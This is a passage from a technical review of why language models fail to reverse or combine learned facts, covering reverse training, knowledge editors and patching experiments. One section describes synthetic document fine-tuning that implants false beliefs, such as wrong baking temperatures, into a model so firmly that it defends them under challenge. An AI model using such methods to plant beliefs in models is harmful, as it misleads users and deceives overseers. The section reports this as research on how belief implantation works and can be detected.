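A model that had learned names as wholes could give a person's full name but not the last name alone, because it had never produced a last name without the first name before it. Word-by-word reversal puts the last name first, and models trained on that text scored higher on last names than on full names. No version could identify a person from the date of birth. Many people shared a date, so a perfect score was impossible, but a model that had learned the links between dates and people would still often have been right. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all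 the other attributes, so the model never had to predict it from the date alone. Models trained on single biographies in the usual order failed in the same way.

Reverse training also works for new facts in larger models. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on Berglund and colleagues' descriptions of invented people. When the original text put the name first, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 89.7% with reversal that kept names whole and 99.0% with reversal in random chunks. When the text put the description first, the reversed questions required the model to produce a long description from a name. Keeping names whole then gave 6%, because the words of the description were still in the wrong order in the reversed text, while random chunks gave 70%. Accuracy in the trained direction hardly changed.

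The gains were much smaller when the researchers used the method in a model's original training. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with one trained on 2 trillion tokens forwards only, which takes the same amount of computation. When given a parent's name and asked for the celebrity child, the reverse-trained model was right at least once in ten attempts on 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for the forward-only model. Its average on standard benchmarks was 47.6%, compared with 49.4% for the forward-only model. Reversing the order of random chunks of text gave a higher benchmark average (48.8%) but a score of only 6.6% on the celebrity questions. Training on reversed text uses computation that could have gone into new text, so the method makes most sense when there is no more new text to train on.

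### Why more text does not cover rare facts

Golovneva and colleagues argue that even training on the whole internet leaves some forms missing, because mentions of facts follow Zipf's law, with a few facts mentioned very often and a great many only rarely. Common facts probably appear in both directions, but a fact that appears only once can appear in just one direction.

Suppose nine out of ten mentions of a certain kind of fact put it in the usual order. A fact with 50 independent mentions has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of never appearing in the other order. With five mentions the chance is 59%, and with one mention it is 90%. Collecting more text adds mentions of facts already covered, but it also brings in new facts that appear only once or twice, so the number of facts missing one order may not shrink.

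Training text can lack some forms of a fact even when the subject is well known, as the case of Tom Cruise's mother suggests. Song lyrics are common, but people nearly always write the lines in the same order. Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the American national anthem comes after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", and it answered correctly. When they gave it that next line and asked for the one before, it quoted the wrong part of the song.

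### Letting the model write out what follows

A model can reverse a fact in its prompt, so it can also write the missing text itself. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. The model correctly answered nearly all the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented people when the documents were in its prompt.

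The fine-tuned model scored close to zero on a test that only compared the probability of the right name with those of three others, so it did worse than guessing. It preferred names that had come after descriptions in training, whatever the question was. This preference can't be the only cause of the failure, because Chaudhry and colleagues' Gemini model could produce all the names on request and still failed.

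Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write out what follows from the training documents and added the results to the fine-tuning data. In one prompt, they asked it to reword and reverse a single sentence. For example, the model should infer from "trillips are taller than zax" that zax are shorter than trillips. In a second prompt, they included the whole training set and asked for everything that follows from one document combined with the rest. After fine-tuning on the enlarged set, the model answered the reversed questions about as well as it did when the documents were in its prompt.

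They also built a harder test from the relations among 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. The fine-tuning data consisted of 2,200 short articles about these categories. Ordinary fine-tuning got more reversals right than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other sentences in the articles helped: a model trained on "birds include eagles" may infer that eagles are a kind of bird partly because it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings. Adding the written-out inferences to the training data improved the results further, often beyond those from putting the articles in the prompt. Neither method helped much with categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

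Fine-tuning also worked better when each sentence of the added text was a separate training example. If a document states a fact and then rewords it, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second. Repeating the names in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies probably failed for the same reason.

This method replaces a person's effort with computation, but it can only add inferences that the model can make from its prompt. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did much worse, even with all the documents in its prompt. They tested only two sizes of one Gemini model.

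### Thousands of documents about one fact

Other researchers generate far more text for each fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this approach, called synthetic document fine-tuning, to teach models 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A language model used this description to write news articles, textbook passages and other documents, which it then criticised and revised.

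The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these generated documents per fact, each starting with a tag, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the false fact appeared in unrelated answers. For comparison, the researchers tried the most convincing of 20 prompts, and AlphaEdit with the description split into single-sentence edits.

Besides asking for the fact, the tests had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all of which depend on oven temperature. Models edited with AlphaEdit often picked up only one aspect of the fact. Prompted models used the fact but tended to abandon it when another model argued against it for four turns. The models trained on documents used it and mostly defended it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference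 in a test with Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

How well this worked depended on the fact. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate false statements from true ones in a smaller Llama model. The probes missed the most plausible false facts, which were all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier recent events. They detected most of the others.

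Varied documents also worked better than rewordings of the original description, as the coverage view predicts. But the documents drew on a description that already included consequences of the fact, so some may have contained answers to the test questions. The results therefore show that training on many varied documents makes a fact widely usable, but not how much the model inferred. The main tests also contain no reversed questions, so it is unclear whether the method helps with them when the documents don't state the fact in reverse order.

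At 40,000 documents per fact, the 24 facts took 960,000 generated documents, whereas ROME needs only one short statement per fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact and also tests a method that needs only 200 to 500. This method also puts the fact in the prompt during fine-tuning, so the model learns to write documents that treat a fact given there as true. It works better than prompting an ordinary model, but repeated challenges dislodge the fact more easily than in a model trained on the full set of documents.

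### Is the reverse form just a second fact?

One objection to adding the reverse form to the training text is that it avoids the problem instead of solving it. A model trained on both "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" can answer questions in both directions by memorising the two sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li accept this point about their own results, writing that the task is "no longer" an inverse search once the biographies put the attributes before the name. Golovneva and colleagues add that a child can learn the general rule from a few examples in both directions, whereas a model needs the reverse form of every fact.

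One reply is that people's writing normally contains both forms. News reports about a new prime minister contain both "Rishi Sunak is the prime minister" and "the prime minister, Rishi Sunak". A model trained on only one order has read less than an ordinary reader would, so its failure partly reflects an artificial test. This is a good reason not to expect the same failure on well-known facts, and it is consistent with the small gap that Calderon and colleagues found for GPT-5. The argument doesn't apply to rare facts, or to an edit that consists of a single sentence.

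Lampinen and colleagues offer a better reply. The reversed sentence contains no new information, because it follows from the original, and writing it out only makes that information easier to reach. If the model writes the sentence itself, the model and its training procedure together have derived the reverse fact from the forward one, so the method is a repair for practical purposes. The objection still holds for what happens inside a training step, since the model learns the reverse answer only after a person or another run of the model has written it down.

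The objection also shows that the coverage view is incomplete as an explanation. It predicts which questions will fail, often very precisely, but doesn't explain why a model needs to see the reverse form at all. That explanation has to come from the view that next-token training strengthens only the predictions required during training. The two views fit together well, since the training text determines which predictions those are.

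### Well-covered facts that still do not combine

Gaps in the training text explain the least about why models fail questions that combine facts. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. For example, 1,000 facts can form almost 500,000 pairs. No training text can include every useful combination, so the model has to learn from examples how to combine facts.

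Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a model that had read five varied, shuffled biographies of each person and could name almost everyone's month of birth. They fine-tuned it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After training on examples about 10,000 people, it was right 75.9% of the time for people not in those examples, although there are only twelve months to classify. When it learned to write down the month first, its accuracy was 94.2%. In a harder task, each of 100 majors had a rank, and the model had to say which of two people had the higher-ranked major. Even with examples about 50,000 people, it scored 53.9% without writing down the majors, compared with 99.6% when it wrote them down. The baseline was 50.5%.

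In these tests, the training text covered both the facts and the form of the question, but the model still could not use the facts without writing them out. The practice questions that CaKE adds to the training text did not help on Shi's bridge questions either.

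## The view that edits write the fact in a form the model cannot use

A model can fail to combine two facts correctly even when it can recall both and has been trained on that kind of question. A third view is that the model can still reason from one fact to the next, but the edit stores the new fact in a layer or form that the next step of the computation can't use. Most of the evidence comes from patching experiments, in which researchers replace one hidden state with another while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

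### A bridge entity that arrives too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated where in the network each lookup happens. They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and discarded those that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it also gave "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of *Imagine*.

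To find out which entity a hidden state represents, the researchers copied the state into another prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the list. If it went on to describe John Lennon, they counted the state as representing him. At the end of phrases like "the performer of *Imagine*", they found the bridge entity (here, Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The bridge entity appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared in higher layers at the end of the question. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it knew both facts but answered wrongly.

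With such a delay, a representation of Lennon may form only above the layers that store his marriage, too late for the second lookup. Biran and colleagues tested this with "back-patching". They copied a hidden state from a higher layer into the same position in a lower one and let the model continue from there, which gave it a second pass through the layers in between. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong.

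These figures are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs to try. The delay was also absent in two of the six models, where the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on wrongly answered questions than on correctly answered ones.

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, found that the bridge entity often doesn't reach the end of the question. When LLaMA-3 knew the second fact but could not use it in any two-hop question they tried, they detected the bridge entity at the end of the question only 17.7% of the time, compared with 67.8% for correctly answered questions. Copying the entity's state to that position was usually the best repair. When the model could use the second fact in some questions but not others, the entity was usually present, and back-patching worked better. They suggest that the signal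 was too weak in these cases.

Yao and colleagues use this picture to explain why different editors fail on different questions. ROME changes an early layer. In the question about the Louvre, the model has to work out the subject, Paris, and may do so only after that layer, in which case it uses the old fact. WISE changes a late layer, and by then the model may already have finished the first lookup with the old fact. In their tests, WISE did worse when the edited fact came first in the chain, and ROME did worse when it came second.

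### Copies of the fact in several layers

If the right layer depends on the question, an editor could write the fact into several layers. He and colleagues computed separate ROME edits for layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 of GPT-J, each starting from the unedited model, and then installed all six edited layers together. Average accuracy on two-hop questions was 16.1% with the layer 5 edit alone and 31.6% with all six.

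The whole gain came from questions that end in the edited fact. When the edited fact came first, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. With six copies, the model may just produce the new object more readily, so it may have answered some of the additional questions correctly without combining facts. The model also lost most unrelated facts and began to repeat itself, and its score for varied text fell from 621 to 290.

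He and colleagues also measured how often the new object displaced the right answer when the edited fact came first. They removed the object from the model's output and counted how many more answers were then correct. In unedited GPT-J, the first fact's object blocked 3.2% of the answers the model would otherwise have got right. After one edit in layer 5 the share was 29.8%, and after six edits it was 55.8%. Writing more copies of the fact makes it more likely that one is in a usable layer, but it also increases this interference.

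### Moving what the model has stored

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked for usable information that fine-tuning had left in the wrong layer. They trained models on biomedical and academic facts the models did not know. For example, a model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then had to say which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of questions like this.

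The researchers then copied the model's own hidden state for the first entity in the question, here the embryo, from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4%. Across six models and both subject areas, this patch multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. The patch used only states the model computed from the question, so the model already had useful information that it wasn't using. As with back-patching, the researchers picked the best layers after seeing the results.

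Dai and colleagues repeated the patches throughout training and reported the results for two facts in detail. Patching began to help once the model had memorised the fact, and more pairs of layers worked as training continued. The model eventually answered without a patch for one fact, but for the other, progress stopped before that point. They attribute this to the loss, which is almost zero once the model gives the right object a probability close to 1, so the weights hardly change. Next-token training therefore does little to make a fact usable once the model can state it.

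Both facts in these chains were new, as they were in Balesni and colleagues' experiment with Russ and Hay, so misplaced storage may also contribute to the failure in that experiment. It can't be the only cause there, because training the two kinds of fact into layers in the right order didn't help.

Dai and colleagues also trained models to make the first entity's middle-layer state match its state in a deeper layer, which nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions with Qwen2.5. Shi tried the method on edits to known entities and got only 11% to 25% on bridge questions, in which the new object is a step towards the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 30%. Moving the stored information to a lower layer is therefore not a general fix, and Shi argues that the information also has the wrong form.

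### What the second step needs

After fine-tuning on the false statement that gelato comes from Portugal, Qwen2.5 still named Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. Each step worked separately in Shi's tests. The edited models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and the unedited models correctly answered 86% to 91% of questions about the second facts, such as Portugal's capital.

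Shi first used an unedited model to locate the layers in which the second step uses the bridge entity. A prompt such as "The capital of the country of citizenship of Lena Hart is" describes the bridge without naming it. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the hidden state in one layer with the model's state at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". The replacement always used the true bridge entity.

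Without a replacement, the three models completed 3% to 6% of these prompts correctly. With a replacement in the early to middle layers, they completed 20% to 26%. When the prompt named the entity, they completed 22% to 34%. These scores are low because Shi had not checked that the models knew the second facts. Replacements in the late layers had little effect. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, layers 2 to 10 worked best.

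In a second experiment, Shi blocked attention from all later tokens to the bridge description, from a chosen layer to the top. Qwen2.5 kept 86% of its correct answers when the block started at layer 22 and 99% when it started at layer 24, so the model needs access to the bridge until about layer 24.

Shi then measured how close the bridge in an edited model comes to the new entity. If h is the hidden state at the bridge description and e is the unedited model's state for the new entity in the same layer, the relative distance is

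‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The distance is 0 if the two states are the same. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE, so neither method brought the bridge closer to the new entity. In most questions, the bridge was still closer to the old entity than to the new one.

Replacing this one state corrected many answers. On 213 bridge questions, written as sentences to complete, the accuracy of edited Qwen2.5 models rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the editing method. Edited Llama-3 models reached 35–45% and Qwen3 models 45–51%. Inserting a state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy, so the effect depended on which entity the new state represented. Conversely, in models that Shi had trained to give the bridge the right state, putting the old entity back lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

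These results show that the second step mostly works when it gets the right input. They don't show that the fine-tuned model held the new entity in some other usable form, because the replacement state came from a sentence that named the entity. Shi's statement that the second step is "intact" is slightly too strong, because the same replacement gave 68% in unedited Qwen2.5 but 54–55% after editing. The edits seem to have done some other damage.

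### Training the bridge to match the entity

Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, adds the missing condition to fine-tuning. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h(d(s)) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h(d(s′)) − h₀(d(s′))‖² / ‖h₀(d(s′))‖²

- L_LM is the usual next-token loss on the edit sentence and six rewordings. It teaches the model to state the fact.
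- L_read pulls the bridge towards the new entity. Here s is the subject, o the new object and d(s) a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The edited model's state at the end of this description is h(d(s)), and e(o) is the unedited model's state for o in "This is about o".
- L_keep protects the same relation for other subjects s′, three per edit. It penalises any difference between the edited model's state h and the unedited model's state h₀ at the end of their descriptions.
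- The weight w is 3, and all states come from the layer where the model stops needing the bridge, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5.

Suppose states have two coordinates, with e(o) = (3, 4) and h(d(s)) = (3, 2). Then L_read is 4/25, or 0.16, which is also the median distance that LEGIBLE reached at layer 24 on the test questions. The model being edited supplies the descriptions, and the training data contains no multi-hop questions.

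The table gives accuracy on the 213 bridge questions. The first row gives the unedited models' accuracy on the same chains with their original facts.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama-3, 8B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 42% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 78% |

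Models edited with LEGIBLE therefore combined new facts more often than unedited models combined facts from their original training. Under a stricter score, which rejects answers that also name the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE falls to 50% on the smaller Qwen2.5, the unedited model to 35% and fine-tuning to 15%.

To test whether the form of the target mattered, Shi changed only what the loss required the bridge to match. Accuracy was 25% to 27% when the target was the vector that represents the new object's name at the model's input, and 22% to 23% when it was the vector that makes the model output the name, so a bridge that only helps the model output "Japan" is not enough.

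LEGIBLE also helped the model use facts it already knew. Shi rewrote true facts in Qwen2.5 with the same method and tested them in two-hop questions whose second relations were not in the training data. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. On Balesni and colleagues' questions that combine a new fact with an old one, Llama-3 scored 49% with LEGIBLE and 17% with fine-tuning.

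The method still damages neighbouring facts. The three smaller models retained 46% to 66% of their earlier facts about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 26% to 42% after fine-tuning and 93% to 99% after AlphaEdit.

LEGIBLE also needs a bridge entity for which the model already has an established state, because it takes the target from that state. A model has no such state for an invented person such as Hay, so these results don't show that LEGIBLE would work when both facts are new. Shi tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters and no reversed questions. The loss changes what "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" represents, but it adds no link from Japan to Lena Hart, so there is little reason to expect it to help with reversed questions.

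### Why an instruction can hide an edit

An edit can also fail when the question requires only the edited fact. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) changed several facts about the same subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. The edited models could complete the statements used for the edits but often failed when a user asked for the same facts in a question or instruction.

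Words placed before the subject change its key, but only slightly in these tests. The keys for statements, questions and instructions had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. Liu and colleagues blame the matrix C⁻¹, which ROME and MEMIT use to protect other facts. This matrix gives extra weight to directions that are rare among ordinary keys, so a small change in such a direction can greatly alter how much of the edit a query receives.

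A made-up example with two coordinates shows how a small change in the key can lose much of the edit. Suppose ordinary keys are nearly always close to zero in the second coordinate, so that C has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited key is (1, 0.1), and an instruction changes it to (1, 0). The two keys are almost parallel, but under ROME's formula the new key gets only 50% of the edit's effect. If C were the identity matrix, it would get 99%.

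To test whether this is enough to lose a fact, the researchers compared two quantities in Qwen2.5. The first is how far the edited layer's output shifts when the form of the prompt changes, which averaged 26.1. The second is how much random noise the value vector can take before the model gives the right answer less than 90% of the time. This tolerance was 92.9 for single edits but only 23.3 when several facts shared a subject, because those facts have the same key and few value vectors work for all of them. The average shift was slightly larger than this lower tolerance. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4, which is within the tolerance.

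The comparison is rough because rewording moves the output in a particular direction, whereas the tolerance describes random noise. The mathematical argument for the amplification is also inconsistent. Under its assumption that the change in the key has no overlap with the edited keys after multiplication by C⁻¹, the edit's contribution to the output wouldn't change at all, so the case for amplification depends on the measurements.

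These measurements apply to several edits of one subject. Single edits tolerate much larger shifts, which suggests that they should easily survive this one, so their failures on reworded questions need another explanation. He and colleagues offer one for GPT-J, where the similarity between the subject's keys in original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25, and accuracy on reworded questions fell with it. This would explain why ROME edits in later layers do so poorly on reworded questions, although the two declining together doesn't prove that one causes the other.

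Liu and colleagues' editor, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix and computes each edit from several wordings of the fact. On Qwen2.5, its accuracy on the edited facts under instructions was 86.7%, compared with 75.5% for the best earlier method for editing several facts about one subject. On reworded questions, RoSE scored 63.8% and the earlier method 52.8%, but the unedited model already scored 38.7%. Each of RoSE's two changes helped when used alone. The gain from using several wordings also fits the view that edits fail because their training text lacks the forms being tested.

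### Practice in reasoning

A rival explanation is that the model has to learn to reason with each new fact, which takes training data that requires such reasoning. CaKE provides this data as practice questions. For an edit that makes a person a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes three people wearing different colours, and the model has to give the citizenship of the one in green. In another, Japan is on page 6 of a book and China is on page 72, and the model has to give the page that shows the person's country. The first exercise requires the model to retrieve the new fact from an indirect description, and the second requires it to use the fact in a further step.

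Yao and colleagues reported that CaKE scored 57.3% on MQuAKE's invented changes with the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, compared with 27.6% for fine-tuning on the plain facts and 17.6% for ROME. With the 70-billion-parameter version, CaKE scored 65.4% and fine-tuning 53.2%, a smaller gap. These scores cover both bridge questions, on which CaKE had no clear advantage in Shi's tests, and questions that end in the new object. Adding CaKE's exercises to LEGIBLE raised the mixed score on Qwen2.5 from 83% to 87% but lowered the bridge score from 71% to 64%, which suggests that the exercises mainly help the model produce the new object.

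In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) argue most directly that updating knowledge is a reasoning problem. They put each new fact in a short story and had the model write multi-hop questions that depend on the fact. One copy of the model answered the questions with the story in its prompt. They then trained another copy, usually without the story in its prompt, to match those answers. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from answers it gave when it had more information.

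The method was tested on Qwen3-32B with realistic updates, such as the appointment of an invented official or chief executive. On multi-hop questions, which needed two or three new facts, the model answered 71.9% correctly without writing out its reasoning, compared with 36.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. But self-distillation on direct questions about single facts already reached 62.5%, so about three quarters of the gain over fine-tuning came without any multi-hop practice.

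*Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) offers a reason why self-distillation might help even without such practice. It argues that fine-tuning on a passage teaches the model to produce each fact only after the words that precede it in the passage, so the fact remains tied to that context. A model that trains on its own answers has to produce the fact in other contexts.

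Shi's version of self-distillation, which used about five questions per edit written by the model itself, scored 34% to 38% on bridge questions, a few points above fine-tuning. This doesn't conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, because Shi used much smaller models and different questions. The two readings do predict different hidden states in the larger model. If Shi is right, successful self-distillation should have moved the bridge towards the new entity, even though its loss does not directly train for this.

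### Editors that learn to spread an update

Another approach keeps the training text for each fact the same but changes how the model learns from it. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) builds on MEND, which trains auxiliary networks so that the edited model can answer reworded questions. PropMEND instead trains these networks so that the model can answer multi-hop questions that follow from the fact. Once trained, the editor needs only a statement of the new fact.

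On RippleEdits, the researchers separated questions whose answer appears in the edit statement from questions whose answer doesn't. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the statement answered 76.0% of the first kind correctly but only 7.8% of the second, down from 9.2% before the edit. PropMEND raised the score on the second kind to 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt, while MEMIT, the next best editor, scored 12.7%. Many of these questions are about obscure people, so the model may not know the second fact needed to answer them.

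Liu, Durrett and Choi therefore built a test around well-known entities. A typical edit adds the facts that an invented person, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model must then name the capital of the country where he spent most of his adult life. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The last column is for a version with auxiliary networks about 20 times larger, trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000.

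| Entities and relations in the test | No edit | MEMIT | Fact in the prompt | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the editor's training data | 8.0% | 16.0% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 16.1% | 59.4% | 34.7% | 42.2% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 13.9% | 58.6% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Both new | 9.1% | 9.6% | 51.9% | 17.7% | 17.8% |

A single change to the weights can therefore let a model use a new fact in further reasoning steps, but the result depends on how the editor is trained and which layers it updates. In a smaller version of PropMEND, training the editor on rewordings instead of multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on familiar entities and relations from 56.7% to 10.6%. Updating the top layers instead of the layers just below them lowered accuracy to 41.2%.

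But the editor seems to learn to spread facts mainly through the entities and relations it has practised on. The larger version solved almost all the familiar cases and gained nothing when both the entities and the relations were new. Yet the model itself answered 51.9% of those new cases correctly when the fact was in its prompt.

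## Can a model answer in reverse without being trained on the reverse?

In the experiments with masked text, models learned to answer in reverse only when training made them predict A from an input containing B. If this is true of every model, training on forward facts inherently produces the asymmetry, and the only fix is to supply the reverse form. Since 2025, three teams have reported models that answer reversed questions about facts they never saw in reverse, while a fourth found that thousands of two-way examples made no difference. Each successful model had something besides the forward facts, and the disagreement is mostly about what that was.

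### Statements that link a name to itself

Ma, Huang and colleagues add statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call these an identity bridge, a term from earlier work by Pengxiao Lin and colleagues on two-hop questions.

After training on forward facts about two couples, their one-layer model could not tell whether Bob's wife was Alice or Carol, because the upper right block of its matrix was all zeros. Now suppose it also trains on an identity statement for each of the four names. Solving the same minimisation again gives this matrix, on the same scale as before and rounded to one decimal:

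| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 12 | 0 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −12 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 12 | −6.9 | −1.7 | −12 |
| **Bob** | 0 | −12 | 10.3 | −1.7 | 12 |
| **Dan** | −12 | 0 | −1.7 | 10.3 | 12 |

The column for "wife of" is again the "husband of" column with the signs changed. For "Bob's wife is", Alice scores −1.7 + 12 = 10.3 and Carol scores −6.9 + 12 = 5.1, while Bob and Dan score −1.7 and −13.7. Alice now has the highest score, 5.2 points above Carol, although no training statement went from Bob to Alice. Ma, Huang and colleagues prove that the right answer scores highest for any number of couples from two up.

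To see why, take the difference between the matching and the non-matching entry in each block and divide it by 12:

| | Wife as input | Husband as input |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife as answer** | 1 | g |
| **Husband as answer** | 1 | 1 |

The identity statements force the two diagonal entries to be at least 1, and the forward facts do the same for the lower left entry. Nothing in the training data fixes g, which measures how much "Bob" favours Alice over Carol. But training moves towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. For g between 0 and 1, this small table contributes

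√(4 + (1 − g)²)

to the norm, or 2.24 at g = 0 and 2 at g = 1. A positive g therefore makes the whole matrix smaller. The rest of the matrix pulls the other way, and the two effects balance at g = 0.44. Without the identity statements, the diagonal entries are zero and the contribution is 1 + |g|, which is smallest at g = 0. That is the reversal curse.

The proof still assumes that the vector for "wife of" is the negative of the vector for "husband of". If "wife of" were a new word with a column of zeros, only Bob's column would affect the answer, and the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Ma, Huang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing word vectors in trained models, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The assumption is plausible for husbands and wives, but less so for relations that are rare in a model's training data.

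### The identity bridge in a pretrained model

Ma, Huang and colleagues then added identity statements to the forward facts on which they had fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, and the model never learned to answer in reverse. They had to rewrite the data for each couple as three questions and answers, which amount to:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (six copies)
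- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

With this data, the model correctly answered about 50% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with 0% after training on forward facts alone. A parent-child version gave similar results.

In the one-layer model, the plain and rewritten data are equivalent because "Alice's husband" is the sum of two vectors. They are not equivalent in Llama, so the theorem can't fully explain the result. Rewriting the data turns reversal into an easier kind of generalisation. If a model learns that two people live in Japan and that one of them speaks Japanese, it may infer that the other does too. Here "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share the name Bob, and the model has learned that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, so it may infer that Bob's wife is Alice too.

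The reversed question is absent from the training data, so this is an exception to the condition that a model must be trained to predict A from B. But the model was trained to give "Alice" as the answer to a question about a wife. The researchers also kept all the statements about a couple in the same training batch, so that each weight update could draw on all of them.

The 50% result is limited because a model can learn "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" by copying the name that follows "the wife of", which leads it to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. Within a few training steps, the model made this mistake on nearly every test question. The error rate fell to about 10% within 200 steps, then slowly rose again. Extra copies of the forward fact helped, probably because the fact then outweighed the copying pattern.

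Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It reached nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but was 10% when they were three tokens long. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, had a large effect too. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Weight decay favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, so the theory predicts that some of it should help.

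### One entity, two representations

The effect of name length fits an explanation by Wang and Sun (2025) in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* The binding problem is how a brain or a network joins information about one thing that it holds in different places. Grosse and colleagues had already suggested that a name depends on the lower layers when it is part of the input and on the upper layers when it is the answer. Wang and Sun argue that a transformer fails to connect these two representations. If so, learning that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone links Tom as subject to Mary as answer, but answering the reversed question requires a link from Mary as subject to Tom as answer.

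One experiment replaced the name of each entity and relation with a single vector, and the model predicted the answer from among these vectors. The models were ordinary GPT-2-style transformers trained with the usual loss. They saw facts about one group of entities in both directions and facts about a separate group in only one direction. The test asked for the missing direction.

The models learned to reverse, with Wang and Sun reporting a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98 for models with 1 to 18 layers and for 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the two-way group. This measure averages scores of 1 when the right answer ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, and so on. The result is the clearest evidence that neither the causal transformer nor its loss rules out reversal, since the models learned the rule from one set of entities and applied it to another. However, training was very long, at up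 to 3 million steps, and the scores come from the saved version of each model that did best on the test.

Wang and Sun then gave two-token names, like a first and last name, to 50,000 two-way entities and the test entities, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy dropped to 0.0% at every depth they tried. Using the same token vectors for input and output made no difference.

To repair this, they used a design based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts internal vectors instead of tokens. The lower layers turn each name into one vector. The upper layers process the question and predict the vector that the lower layers would produce for the answer. The loss is lower when this prediction is closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. An entity therefore has the same vector whether it is the subject or the answer.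 The mean reciprocal rank was 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, but only 0.230 with 3 lower and 18 upper layers.

Wang and Sun attribute the decline to what they call entanglement. Let a and b be the vectors of two entities in the same batch, and α and β the activations that produce them inside an MLP layer. One training step with step size η changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

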